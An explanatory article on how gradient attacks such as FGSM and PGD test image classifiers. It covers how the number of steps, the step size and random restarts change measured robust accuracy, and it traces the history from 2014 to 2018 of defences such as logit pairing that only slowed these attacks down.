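# How many steps, restarts and what step sizes a gradient attack needs to test a model reliably

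## What a gradient attack does and how its strength is set

A gradient attack searches for inputs that a machine-learning model gets wrong. It starts with an input the model classifies correctly, usually an image, and changes it in small steps, each in a direction that increases the model's error. A changed input that the model misclassifies is an adversarial example if it stays within a permitted limit. Researchers use gradient attacks to measure how robust a classifier is, and they usually choose projected gradient descent (PGD), which *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still describes as the standard benchmark attack.

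The tester chooses how many steps the attack takes, how large they are, and how often it restarts from a new point, and the result depends on these settings. In *RobustBench*, a public ranking of robust image classifiers, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2021) warn that a badly chosen step size or number of steps can make a model look more robust than it is.

### Classifiers, losses and the permitted change

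A classifier takes an image as a list of numbers, x, and computes a raw score, called a logit, for each class. It predicts the class with the highest logit. Much of the research uses CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. Each photograph has 32 by 32 points with three colour values per point, so x holds 3,072 numbers, which researchers loosely call pixels. The other common test set is MNIST, which contains greyscale images of handwritten digits.

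An attack needs a quantity that rises gradually as the model comes closer to a mistake. The yes-or-no question of whether the prediction is wrong will not do, because a tiny change to a pixel almost never flips the answer, and its gradient is therefore zero nearly everywhere. The attacker maximises a surrogate loss instead. Write z(i) for the logit of class i and y for the correct class. The two most common surrogates, according to Gowal, Uesato and colleagues (2019), in *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing*, are

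cross-entropy loss = −z(y) + log Σᵢ exp(z(i))

margin loss = −z(y) + the largest z(i) among the wrong classes.

Suppose a picture shows a cat and the logits for cat, dog and truck are 5, 3 and 1. The margin loss is −2 and the cross-entropy loss is 0.14. If a change to the pixels raises the dog logit to 6, the margin loss becomes +1, the cross-entropy loss becomes 1.32, and the model predicts a dog. A positive margin loss always means a wrong prediction, but with ten classes, a cross-entropy loss between about 0.69 and 2.30 can come from a right or a wrong one. Gowal and colleagues still found that the two losses perform about equally well on most models.

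An attack is usually limited in how much it may change each pixel. The standard limit for CIFAR-10 is ε = 8/255, which lets a pixel's brightness rise or fall by at most eight levels on the usual scale from 0 to 255, too little to change what the picture shows. The set of all images within this limit is the ℓ∞ ball of radius ε around x. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) concede in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that such a limit matches real threats poorly, but they argue that a model which fails under it will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions too.

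The attacker in these tests has "white-box" access, meaning full knowledge of the model and its weights, and so can compute the gradient, which is how the loss changes with each pixel. Giving the attacker this access follows an old security rule that a defence should not depend on keeping its design secret. The gradient makes it feasible to search for inputs on which the model fails. If a model fails on one random input in a billion, a million random trials have less than a 0.1% chance of exposing the failure.

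### The PGD update

PGD repeats a single operation. If xₜ is the image after t steps, the next image is

xₜ₊₁ = Π[ xₜ + α · sign(∇L(xₜ, y)) ]

The gradient ∇L holds one number per pixel, the rate at which the surrogate loss L rises as that pixel gets brighter. The sign function keeps only the direction, +1 or −1, so every pixel with a nonzero gradient moves by the step size α, however steep its slope. The projection Π then returns any pixel that has left the permitted region to the nearest permitted value. For the ℓ∞ ball, this is clipping. If the limit is eight levels, a pixel that has moved eleven levels from its original value goes back to eight. Implementations also clip to the valid brightness range.

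The tester has to fix five things:

- the number of steps in a run
- the step size α, together with a step schedule if α changes during the run
- the starting point, which is either the original image or a random point in the ball
- the number of random restarts, meaning runs from different random points
- the surrogate loss

An input counts as broken if any run breaks it. Attacks very commonly use the sign of the gradient to set each step, but Gowal and colleagues usually preferred Adam, an optimiser that scales each pixel's move according to earlier gradients.

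### Two updates by hand

Take an image of two grey pixels with brightness 120 and 60, and a classifier with three classes, A, B and C, of which A is correct. Let u and v be the changes to the two pixels, each between −8 and 8. Suppose the logits depend on them as follows:

z(B) − z(A) = −9 + 0.5u + 0.5v

z(C) − z(A) = −10 − u + 0.5v

The margin loss is the larger of these two numbers. The step size in this example is 6 levels, which is larger than usual, so that the projection takes effect.

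A first run starts at the random point u = 3, v = −2. Class B trails A by 8.5 and class C trails by 14, so the margin loss is −8.5 and its gradient, which comes from B alone, is 0.5 for each pixel. Both signs are positive, so the step increases both values, to u = 9, v = 4, and the projection cuts u back to 8. The loss rises to −3. A second step leads to u = 14, v = 10, and the projection cuts both back to 8, a corner of the square. The loss there is −1, so the model still predicts A, and every further step ends in the same corner.

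A second run starts at u = −4, v = 1. Here C is the closer rival, the loss is −5.5, and the gradient is −1 for the first pixel and 0.5 for the second. One step moves the image to u = −10, v = 7, and projection brings it back to u = −8, v = 7. The loss is now +1.5 and the model predicts C, so the image with pixels 112 and 67 is an adversarial example.

The starting value of u decides the outcome. Any run that starts with u above −2/3 climbs towards B and fails, and these starting points cover 54% of the square. The probability that every random run fails is 29% with two runs and less than 5% with five. A run from the unaltered image always fails, however many steps it takes. Gowal and colleagues use a similar case, with a single pixel, to explain why an attack can miss an adversarial example even when the classifier is linear. Experiments are needed to find out how often attacks fail this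 way on deep networks, which are not linear.

### Why every result is an upper bound

Robust accuracy, in the strict sense, is the share of test inputs that a model classifies correctly under every permitted change. Nobody can compute it exactly for a large network; as Croce and colleagues note, the problem is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer. Testers run an attack and count the inputs that survive. An adversarial example, once found, settles the matter for that input. A failed search settles nothing, because the input may be robust or the attack may have ended in the wrong corner. The two cases look identical in the results, so

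measured robust accuracy = true robust accuracy + share of inputs whose adversarial examples the attack missed.

The second term cannot be negative, so every measurement is an upper bound. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, express the same gap in terms of loss and call it the model's "obscurity" to a given attack. They contrast it with ordinary test error, where an average over a random sample of test images is roughly as likely to be too high as too low, and a larger sample makes it more precise. The error from a weak attack always makes the model look more robust than it is, and adding test images does not reduce it.

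The gap can be about 40 percentage points. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, retested a CIFAR-10 classifier with a published robust accuracy of 66.9% and measured 26.93%. The ten RobustBench models that *Auto-ART* (2026) used in its experiments range from 43.21% to 70.69%, so an error of that size would move a model from near the top of the range to well below the bottom.

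An attack gives an upper bound on robust accuracy, and mathematical proof can sometimes give a lower bound close to it. A certificate proves that no permitted change to a particular input can alter the model's prediction, and the share of inputs with certificates is the lower bound. One MNIST classifier, trained with such proofs in mind, had a proven lower bound of 93.32% and an accuracy of 93.96% under Croce and Hein's attacks, which left an uncertainty of only 0.64 percentage points. For most networks the certificates are far too weak for this, so a tester can only improve the attack.

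### The budget

The cost of an attack on one input is roughly the number of steps times the number of runs. The notation "100×20" stands for 100 steps with 20 restarts, or 2,000 gradient computations, and for a test set of 10,000 images that can mean 20 million. (Many papers also speak of a "perturbation budget", by which they mean ε.) Recent evaluations differ a good deal in what they spend:

- *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) used 20 steps with three restarts, a budget of 60, and a step size of 0.25ε.
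- *MemLoss* (2025) reports a test with 40 steps and five restarts, a budget of 200, with a step size of 0.01, or about 0.32ε.
- *Auto-ART* sets 100 steps as its default, with a step size of 2/255, which is again a quarter of ε.

With a step size of ε/4, it takes eight steps to move a pixel's value from one side of the ball to the other. A 20-step attack therefore has some steps left for changes of direction, and a 100-step attack has plenty.

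The product of steps and restarts doesn't show how the tester divided the budget. A single run of 2,000 steps takes as much computation as 20 runs of 100 steps, but in the two-pixel example the long run never escapes a bad start, while the twenty short runs almost certainly succeed. Gowal and colleagues say it is unclear how best to divide a limited budget. As a rule of thumb, they tune the other settings with a single run, then add as many restarts as the hardware allows. Step counts are also hard to compare between attacks, because some attacks need one forward and one backward pass per step, while others run restarts or searches for good settings within a single counted step. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) therefore counts every forward and backward pass through the model.

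The limit on an attack's computation reflects how long the tester was willing to run it, and rarely how long a real adversary would. Carlini and colleagues see few realistic situations in which an attacker could run 100 steps but not 1,000. If robust accuracy keeps falling as the limit is raised, the figures from the weaker attacks were too high.

### Adversarial training and the questions it raises

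The most robust models come from training on the attack itself. Ordinary training adjusts the weights θ of a network so that the average loss on the training data is small. Adversarial training, as Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, defined it, minimises the average of the worst loss within the ball:

min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

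Here δ is the change to the image and E is the average over the data. The inner maximisation is the attacker's problem, which PGD solves approximately. Training then updates the weights on the altered images as if they were ordinary data, and the next batch is attacked using the new weights. For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used only seven steps of 2/255 from one random start. They saw no benefit in restarts, since each image would get a new starting point the next time it came up.

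Danskin's theorem, a result in optimisation, supports this procedure. Under certain conditions, the gradient at the true worst δ shows how to change the weights to lower the min-max objective. These conditions do not quite hold, because networks are not differentiable everywhere and PGD finds only approximate maxima, but the adversarial loss still fell steadily in the experiments.

Adversarial training reduces the loss that PGD finds, but the true worst-case loss may be higher. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) states that the true worst-case loss lies between the loss an attack reaches, which is a lower bound, and the upper bound a proof guarantees. Adversarial training lowers the lower bound, which can fall because adversarial examples have disappeared from the ball or because they are still there and PGD no longer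 finds them.

Researchers have therefore had to settle three questions about the attack and its settings.

Studies differ on when more steps and restarts stop helping. In *Geometry Is Not Robustness* the loss levelled off before the twentieth step, and *MemLoss* found that more steps or restarts lowered robust accuracy only slightly. For the same radius of 8/255, Carlini and colleagues expected attacks to need up to 100 or 1,000 steps of one brightness level each, and they cite a case that needed a million. Smaller steps cover less ground, which explains part of the difference, and the rest depends on the model. Results may also level off only because every run is stuck.

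Many testers keep the step size α constant, often at about ε/10. Gowal and colleagues found that the usual combination of this constant step, the sign function and cross-entropy loss was never the best choice on any model they tried. Croce and Hein blamed the fixed step size for some of PGD's failures and designed Auto-PGD, which adjusts the step size as it runs.

Adversarial training may only slow the search for adversarial examples, or it may move the decision boundary (the surface in the space of images where the prediction changes) out of the ε-ball around an image. If it only slows the search, an attack with enough steps will eventually break most of the images that survived a short test, and published robust accuracy largely reflects how soon the testers stopped. If it moves the boundary out of the ball, more steps won't break those images, because no adversarial example exists within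 ε.

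## 2014 to 2017: from one gradient step to many

The first widely used gradient attack took only one step. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced it as the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇L(x, y))

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) is the PGD update with a single step of size ε from the unaltered image. It needs no projection, because it changes every pixel with a nonzero gradient by exactly ε, the most the ball allows. Earlier researchers had used a general-purpose optimiser, L-BFGS, which found adversarial examples reliably but required too much computation to run during training. FGSM needs only one gradient computation. Within three years, experiments had shown that FGSM can badly overstate robustness, and researchers moved to attacks with dozens of steps.

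### Why one step can be enough

Suppose the loss is linear around x, with slope gᵢ for pixel i. A change δ then raises the loss by Σ gᵢδᵢ. Each pixel contributes separately, and it contributes most when it moves by the full ε in the direction of its slope. The largest possible rise is therefore

ε · Σ |gᵢ|

and FGSM achieves it. Further steps cannot add anything.

Goodfellow and colleagues used the same sum to explain why adversarial examples exist. If an image has n pixel values and the slopes have average size m, the loss rises by εmn, which grows with n even though no value changes by more than ε. A CIFAR-10 photograph has 3,072 values, so with an average slope of 0.0002 per brightness level, changing each value by eight levels can raise the margin loss by almost 5, for example from −2 to nearly +3.

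For logistic regression, a linear classifier with two classes, FGSM finds the exact worst case. Goodfellow and colleagues trained one to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99% at ε = 0.25, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. The approximation also worked well on a neural network, which misclassified 89.4% of the altered MNIST images at the same ε. When they moved an image along the attack direction and plotted the network's logits, each line consisted of a few nearly straight segments.

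*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) later tested this explanation by computing exactly where a network changes from one linear piece to the next. Images and their FGSM versions lay on different pieces, and the FGSM direction crossed more boundaries than a random direction did. The loss is therefore not strictly linear, but FGSM can still work when the slopes change from piece to piece, as long as the gradient keeps the same sign for most pixels all the way to the edge of the allowed perturbation.

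### What goes wrong when the loss curves

Suppose an attack can change a single pixel by any amount u between −8 and 8, and the loss is u − u²/8. At u = 0 the slope is +1, so FGSM moves to u = 8, where the loss is 0, the same as at the start. The maximum loss is 2, at u = 4. An attack with steps of size 1 reaches that point in four steps and stays there because the gradient is zero.

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, proposed such an attack and named it the basic iterative method. It is PGD without the random start. It moved each pixel by one brightness level per step and ran for min(ε + 4, 1.25ε) steps, or 10 steps for ε = 8 and 20 for ε = 16. They compared it with FGSM on the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. FGSM halved the accuracy of an undefended network at ε = 2, but lowered it almost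 no further until ε = 32. The basic iterative method was stronger than FGSM up to about ε = 48.

A plateau like FGSM's may mean that the attack is missing adversarial examples. A larger ball contains every image in a smaller one, so true robust accuracy can only fall or stay level as ε grows. In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016), measured accuracy even rose, from 27.2% at ε = 8 to 29.5% at ε = 16. The paper used a one-step targeted attack, which moves the image towards the class to which the network assigns the lowest probability. The attack always moves the full distance, so with a larger ε it can overshoot closer adversarial examples.

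In the same paper, Kurakin and colleagues trained an ImageNet network on examples from this one-step attack. At ε = 8, the network classified 74.5% of the attacked images correctly, close to its 77.6% on unaltered images. Under the iterated version of the attack, which took ten steps, its accuracy fell to 3.0%, only slightly above the 1.8% of a network with ordinary training.

Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, explained how this happens. Training against a one-step attack lowers the loss at the point where that step lands. A network can achieve this by becoming robust throughout the ball, or by curving its loss surface near the image so that the gradient there no longer leads to adversarial examples. The second solution satisfies the training objective equally well and is a case of gradient masking, in which a model's gradients become useless to an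 attacker although adversarial examples still exist.

Their measurements on the ImageNet network fit the second solution. The average cosine similarity between the changes made by a one-step and a multi-step attack (1 means the same direction, 0 a right angle) was 0.13 for an ordinary network and 0.02 for the trained one. The trained network's gradients were also larger on average than the ordinary network's, so its loss was not flat near the images.

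Tramèr and colleagues then used half of ε for a random step and the other half for a gradient step, at ε = 16. This raised the trained network's error rate to 64.8%, from 26.6% under the plain one-step attack. Two gradient steps of the same size reached only 58.3%, so the gradient at the original image was a less effective first direction than a random one. On the ordinary network, two gradient steps were more effective, producing an error rate of 86.3% compared with 80.0% for the random start.

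A random first step does not always make FGSM a stronger attack. Mądry and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on FGSM examples, and its accuracy was 95.1% under FGSM, 95.0% under FGSM with a random first step, and 0.0% under seven steps of PGD. The network was more accurate under FGSM than on unaltered images, where it scored 90.3%. Kurakin and colleagues had seen the same effect on ImageNet and called it label leaking. FGSM uses the correct label to compute its change to the image, and the change is so predictable that a network can learn to infer the label from it. The effect disappeared when they used an iterated attack.

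### The reach condition

Several small steps can follow a curved loss, but they must also cover enough ground. A sign step moves a pixel by at most α, so after k steps the pixel is at most kα away from where it began. An attack that starts at the original image can reach the edge of the ball only if

k · α ≥ ε

If k steps of size α add up to less than the limit ε, the attack searches only a ball of radius kα, and the measured accuracy applies only to that smaller radius. Kurakin and colleagues chose their number of steps with this in mind. Tramèr and colleagues write the condition for reaching the full radius as α ≥ ε/k, and *Similarity-based Gray-box Adversarial Attack Against Deep Face Recognition* (2022) gives it as a minimum of ε/α steps. This condition is still easy to miss. *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?* (2023) found that some standard step sizes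 were too small, so the changes stayed well inside the limit.

The edge of the ball matters because a nearly linear loss is highest at a corner, where every pixel has moved as far as allowed. *Rethinking PGD Attack* (2023) tracked a seven-step PGD attack on a robust CIFAR-10 model with ε = 8/255. The share of pixels at the edge rose from 31.7% after the first step to 86.9% after the last.

With a random start, a pixel may begin at the opposite edge of its allowed range, so k steps of size α are guaranteed to be enough to cross only if kα ≥ 2ε. Mądry and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 with seven steps of two levels, which cover 14 of the 16 levels, so about one pixel in eight starts too far away to reach the edge its gradient points towards. Even when kα ≥ 2ε, a pixel can fail to reach an edge if its gradient keeps changing sign, because it then moves back and forth.

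A study from July 2026 shows what happens when the condition fails. Rajhans and Khawarev (2026), in *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*, tested small neural networks that detect phishing sites and network intrusions from tables of numerical features. They had found earlier that ten steps of PGD did less damage than one step of FGSM, and reviewers had asked why. They therefore repeated the test with five step sizes. Their robustness index is the model's accuracy averaged over radii from 0 to 0.30, so a higher value means a weaker attack. On the intrusion data they obtained:

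| Attack | Largest total movement | Robustness index |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM, one step of size ε | ε | 0.713 |
| PGD, 10 steps of 0.005 | 0.05 | 0.776 |
| PGD, 10 steps of 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.761 |
| PGD, 10 steps of 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.724 |
| PGD, 10 steps of 0.05 | 0.50, clipped to ε | 0.679 |
| PGD, 10 steps of 0.10 | 1.00, clipped to ε | 0.674 |

At the largest radius, 0.30, ten steps can reach the edge only if each is at least 0.03. This is consistent with the results, in which PGD overtook FGSM between step sizes of 0.02 and 0.05. Rajhans and Khawarev instead attribute PGD's weaker results at smaller step sizes to the projection, and write that ten steps of 0.01 add up to the full radius of 0.30, but they add up to 0.10. They also regard the effect as specific to normalised tabular data, but the same arithmetic applies to images. Their recommended step size, ε divided by the number of steps,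 is large enough to reach the edge, but only if the attack uses every step to get there.

### The tests of 2017

Kurakin and colleagues had also tried training on iterated examples, but it didn't help, and they suspected that much larger networks might be necessary. Mądry and colleagues succeeded on MNIST and CIFAR-10. They also found that network size mattered, because their smallest networks predicted the same class for every image when trained against PGD. They then attacked their best models with different numbers of steps and restarts, using a step size of 0.01 at ε = 0.3 on MNIST and 2/255 at ε = 8/255 on CIFAR-10. All of the PGD runs met the reach condition from the centre.

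| Model | Attack | Gradient computations per image | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | none | 0 | 98.8% |
| MNIST | FGSM | 1 | 95.6% |
| MNIST | PGD 40×1 | 40 | 93.2% |
| MNIST | PGD 100×1 | 100 | 91.8% |
| MNIST | PGD 40×20 | 800 | 90.4% |
| MNIST | PGD 100×20 | 2,000 | 89.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | none | 0 | 87.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | FGSM | 1 | 56.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | PGD, 7 steps | 7 | 50.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | PGD, 20 steps | 20 | 45.8% |

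One-step attacks overstated the robustness of both models, but by far less than they did for the networks trained against one-step attacks. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was about 10 percentage points higher under FGSM than under 20 steps of PGD, compared with 95 points higher for the FGSM-trained network.

On MNIST, going from one run to twenty lowered accuracy by 2.8 points, twice as much as the 1.4 points from 60 extra steps. But the restarts took 760 additional gradient computations per image instead of 60, so each extra computation lowered accuracy about six times as much when used for longer runs. Together, restarts and extra steps lowered accuracy by 3.9 points, nearly the sum of their separate effects, which suggests that they mostly caused errors on different images. Mądry and colleagues did not report a single run of 800 or 2,000 steps, so their results don't show how best to divide a fixed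 number of gradient computations between steps and restarts.

For CIFAR-10, "Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" reports no restarts and no PGD run longer than 20 steps. Accuracy was still falling at 20 steps, where it was 4.2 percentage points lower than at 7, but the paper states that other settings brought no significant further decrease. A 30-step run with a margin-based loss gave 46.8% accuracy.

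### A hundred thousand random starts

Mądry and colleagues wanted to know whether such attacks come close to the worst case. The loss of a deep network is not concave, so PGD can get stuck at a local maximum, as the first run did in the two-pixel example. For both normally and adversarially trained networks, they took five images from each dataset, started PGD from 100,000 random points around each image, and continued every run until the loss stopped rising.

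The runs ended at many different maxima, which were about as far apart as random points in the ball. The changes to the image were almost at right angles to one another. The loss dipped along the straight line between two maxima but stayed well above the loss at a random point. Some of the changes pointed against the gradient at the original image, a direction that FGSM never takes.

For any one image and network, however, the final losses were nearly equal, with no outliers among the 100,000 runs. Adversarially trained networks had much lower final losses than ordinary ones. In a separate test with 20 runs per image, the loss also levelled off after a small number of steps. The loss levelled off in *Geometry Is Not Robustness* too, but the average curves looked very similar for adversarially trained models with very different robust accuracy. A flat curve shows that the search has stalled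 but gives little information about how many images the attack has broken.

Restarts can help even when all runs end at about the same loss. On MNIST, the model misclassified about 280 more of the 10,000 test images under twenty runs than under one. When an image's final losses lie close to the point where the prediction changes, small differences between runs are enough for some to change the prediction while others don't.

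The experiment tested each image thoroughly but covered only five images. Because none of the 100,000 runs produced an outlier, starting points that lead to a much higher loss very probably make up less than 0.003% of the ball. But if such points were more common in 3% of all test images, a random sample of five would include none of those images 86% of the time.

From these results, Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no first-order attack would find much higher maxima of the loss than PGD does, so a network that resists PGD would resist all first-order attacks. These are attacks that use only the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. They acknowledged that isolated maxima with a much higher loss may exist, but claimed that gradient methods would rarely find them. They compared this to cryptography, which assumes an attacker with limited computing power.

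The attacks in Mądry and colleagues' tables only partly support the conjecture. Changes computed on other networks did less damage than direct attacks, and left the CIFAR-10 model with at least 64.2% accuracy. But every direct attack was either FGSM or a form of PGD, so the tables don't test any other kind of gradient search. The conjecture also doesn't specify how many steps and restarts a network must withstand to count as resistant to PGD. Changing those two settings lowered the MNIST model's accuracy from 93.2% to 89.3%. Mądry and colleagues released both models and invited others to attack them, and over the next two years attackers lowered the measured accuracy of both.

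## 2018: defences that only slowed the attack down

Mądry and colleagues had tested adversarial training only on small images. In *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018) applied it to ImageNet, where networks with earlier defences had misclassified about 99% of images under strong multi-step attacks. They also proposed three new training methods, which seemed to make networks much more robust with little extra computation. Later that year, two other groups attacked networks trained with these methods. They used more steps, larger steps or thousands of restarts, and most of the apparent robustness disappeared.

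### Pairing and squeezing logits

Adversarial training uses an attacked version x′ of each training image x, but nothing in its objective tells the network that x′ is a version of x and not some other picture of the same class. Adversarial logit pairing supplies this information by adding a penalty when the two images produce different logits:

total loss = adversarial training loss + λ · average of D(z(x), z(x′))

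Here z(x) is the list of logits for image x, D measures the distance between two such lists, and λ is the penalty's weight.

Clean logit pairing applies the same penalty to two unaltered images picked at random, which usually belong to different classes. Kannan and colleagues included it as a control experiment and were surprised that it worked. They suspected it worked by keeping the logits small, so they also tried penalising the size of the logits directly, which they called logit squeezing. Neither method needs an attack during training, while training against a k-step attack takes roughly k times as long as ordinary training. Both methods relied on adding random noise to the training images.

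On ImageNet, with ε = 16/255 and targeted attacks, adversarial logit pairing had a robust accuracy of 27.9%. Adversarial training alone reached 3.9%, and the best earlier defence reached 1.5%. On MNIST, logit squeezing reached 86.4%, although the network was trained without adversarial examples.

The attacks behind these figures were short. On ImageNet, Kannan and colleagues used at most ten steps of at most two brightness levels each, or 20 levels in total. An attack that starts at the original image can reach the edge of the ball, 16 levels away, but then has at most four levels left to change direction. Kannan and colleagues acknowledged that they had no proof of robustness and that someone might develop stronger attacks.

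Small logits alone cannot protect a network. Shafahi, Ghiasi and colleagues (2019), in *Label Smoothing and Logit Squeezing*, used a linear approximation to estimate the smallest change per pixel that turns the correct class y into class j:

ε_L = (z(y) − z(j)) / Σᵢ |gᵢ|

where gᵢ is the slope of z(y) − z(j) at pixel i. Dividing every logit by ten makes the numerator and the denominator ten times smaller, so ε_L stays the same, and so do the predictions. In their MNIST experiments, logit squeezing without noise gave a robust accuracy of 0% and noise without squeezing about 11%, but the two together gave up to 79% under 40 steps of PGD. The combination reduced the slopes and widened the gap between the logits, which raises ε_L. But ε_L depends only on the slopes at the original image. If the loss is flat there and steep a few levels further away, ε_L is too large and the first steps of an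 attack get little guidance from the gradient.

### A thousand steps against the released model

Kannan and colleagues released code and trained models. Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018) attacked one of these models in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*. According to their code repository, *adversarial logit pairing analysis*, the model was a ResNet-v2-50 network for ImageNet photographs reduced to 64 by 64 pixels.

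They began with the evaluation code that came with the models, which ran 20 steps of PGD by default. Raising this to 100 lowered accuracy significantly. They then wrote their own PGD attack and ran it until it converged or reached 1,000 steps. At ε = 16/255, the targeted attack reduced accuracy to 0.6% and made the network predict the chosen wrong class for 98.6% of the images. An untargeted attack, which accepts any wrong class, reduced accuracy to 0.1%.

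Engstrom and colleagues also recorded the loss after every step. The attack generally took more steps to converge on the network with logit pairing than on an ordinary network, but both networks ended with roughly 0% accuracy. They also criticised Kannan and colleagues for training against targeted attacks, which raise the logit of one particular wrong class and may miss the perturbation that is worst for the correct class.

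In private correspondence, Kannan and colleagues accepted the result but said the figures in their paper came from different models, which they had not released. The 27.9% was for an Inception v3 network, which has a different design. The gap between 27.9% and 0.6% is therefore partly due to the change of model, so it does not measure the effect of the extra steps. The change from 20 to 100 steps on a single model is better evidence, but Engstrom and colleagues give no percentages for it. Carlini and colleagues later asked researchers to release the exact model they had evaluated, because releasing a different one makes comparisons much less useful.

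### A grid of settings and 10,000 restarts

In *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018) measured the same models under weak and strong attacks. They trained their own networks with clean logit pairing and logit squeezing because Kannan and colleagues had not released any. They tried PGD with a grid of step sizes and numbers of steps, then repeated a strong combination from many random starting points. Each test used 1,000 images. The radius was 76.5 brightness levels (0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1) for MNIST and 16 levels, twice the usual limit, for CIFAR-10.

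The short run in the table below had 40 steps of 2.55 levels on MNIST and 10 steps of 2 levels on CIFAR-10. The long run had 200 steps of 50 levels on MNIST and 400 steps of 4 levels on CIFAR-10. The last column gives the accuracy after repeating the long run 10,000 times per image on MNIST and 100 times per image on CIFAR-10.

| Data | Training method | Short run | Long run | Long run with restarts |
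|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | ordinary | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| MNIST | clean logit pairing | 62.4% | 29.1% | 4.1% |
| MNIST | logit squeezing | 70.6% | 39.0% | 5.0% |
| MNIST | adversarial training | 95.2% | 92.7% | 88.0% |
| MNIST | ordinary, plus adversarial logit pairing | 96.0% | 93.8% | 88.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | ordinary | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | clean logit pairing | 2.8% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
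| CIFAR-10 | logit squeezing | 27.0% | 7.0% | 1.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | adversarial training | 16.0% | 7.6% | 6.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | ordinary, plus adversarial logit pairing | 23.6% | 11.7% | 10.7% |

On MNIST, the accuracy of the network trained with logit squeezing was 65.6 percentage points lower under the strongest attack than under the weakest, a short run. The adversarially trained network lost 7.2 points, so the short run had overstated its robustness too, but the network still classified 88.0% of the images correctly after up to two million gradient computations per image. On CIFAR-10, the short run ranked the networks wrongly, with logit squeezing appearing 11 points more robust than adversarial training when it was 5 points less robust under the strongest attack.

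The long run changed both the step size and the number of steps, so the table does not separate their effects. In the full grid for MNIST, the default settings did worse than combinations with more and larger steps. A step of 50 levels is about two thirds of ε, far more than the usual quarter or tenth. Steps that large may carry an attack across a small dip in the loss that would stop one with small steps.

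Mosbach and colleagues found such dips when they moved a test image along two random directions and plotted the loss as a surface. For clean logit pairing on MNIST, the surface had many local maxima where PGD can get stuck. Engstrom and colleagues had seen a similar bumpy surface around some images for adversarial logit pairing, with a lower loss close to the image.

Such plots are weak evidence by themselves. They show a single plane in a space of hundreds or thousands of dimensions, and a longer search doesn't always succeed when the surface is bumpy. With adversarial logit pairing on MNIST, the loss had a local maximum at the original image, yet the network kept an accuracy of 88.9%. Shafahi and colleagues found smooth surfaces for a CIFAR-10 network with logit squeezing and took them as a sign that its gradients were not misleading. But their plots also showed that random directions hardly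 change the loss, and a smooth surface along those directions is weak evidence about the path of an attack.

Mosbach and colleagues took the MNIST network with clean logit pairing, ran PGD from 10,000 random points around a single image, and plotted a histogram of the final cross-entropy losses. They marked −ln(0.1), or about 2.30, on the histogram. A loss above this means the network gives the correct class a probability of less than 10%. The other nine classes then share more than 90%, so at least one of them is more probable than the correct class and the prediction is wrong. For some images, PGD reached such a loss only from a good starting point.

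Mądry and colleagues had found no such differences among their 100,000 runs per image, but they had tested only ordinary and adversarially trained networks. A single run gives little evidence of whether a network trained with clean logit pairing is robust.

Adversarial logit pairing did better than the two methods that need less computation. Mosbach and colleagues measured gains over adversarial training of at most 1.7 points on MNIST and 3.4 points on CIFAR-10. They were not sure that these gains were real robustness, since the method might only have made successful attacks harder to find. On Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, Kannan and colleagues' released model had 31.8% accuracy under a short attack, 10.0% under a long one and 3.6% after 100 restarts. A network trained only on attacked images ended at 16.3%. Adding logit pairing raised this to 16.5% but lowered accuracy on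 unaltered images by 4.2 points.

Training against untargeted attacks, as Engstrom and colleagues had suggested, made a larger difference. It raised the accuracy of a Tiny ImageNet network trained on half unaltered and half attacked images from 9.4% to 17.9% under the strongest targeted attack.

### From ten steps to thousands

By the end of 2018, attacks on ImageNet networks had grown from ten steps to 2,000. *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2018) describes the first known 2,000-step test on ImageNet and points out that adversarial logit pairing had faced only ten steps. The networks were adversarially trained with 30 steps of PGD, and some had extra layers that filter noise out of their internal features. Under targeted attacks with ε = 16/255, the best network with these layers was 55.7% accurate after 10 steps, 45.5% after 100 and 42.6% after 2,000. Without the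 layers, the same network's accuracy fell from 52.5% after 10 steps to 39.2% after 2,000. Accuracy changed little over the last thousand steps.

The ten-step attack started from a random point and used steps of 1.6 levels, so it could move each pixel at most 16 of the 32 levels between opposite edges of the ball. About half of the pixels started too far away to reach the edge their gradient pointed towards, which explains part of the early drop.

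These results also made adversarial training on ImageNet look more effective than it had in the work of Kannan and colleagues, who reported only 3.9% accuracy. The networks in *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness* had a different design, and training the larger one took 128 graphics processors about 52 hours, even without the extra layers. That network still had 39.2% accuracy after 2,000 attack steps, so a very long attack doesn't break every network.

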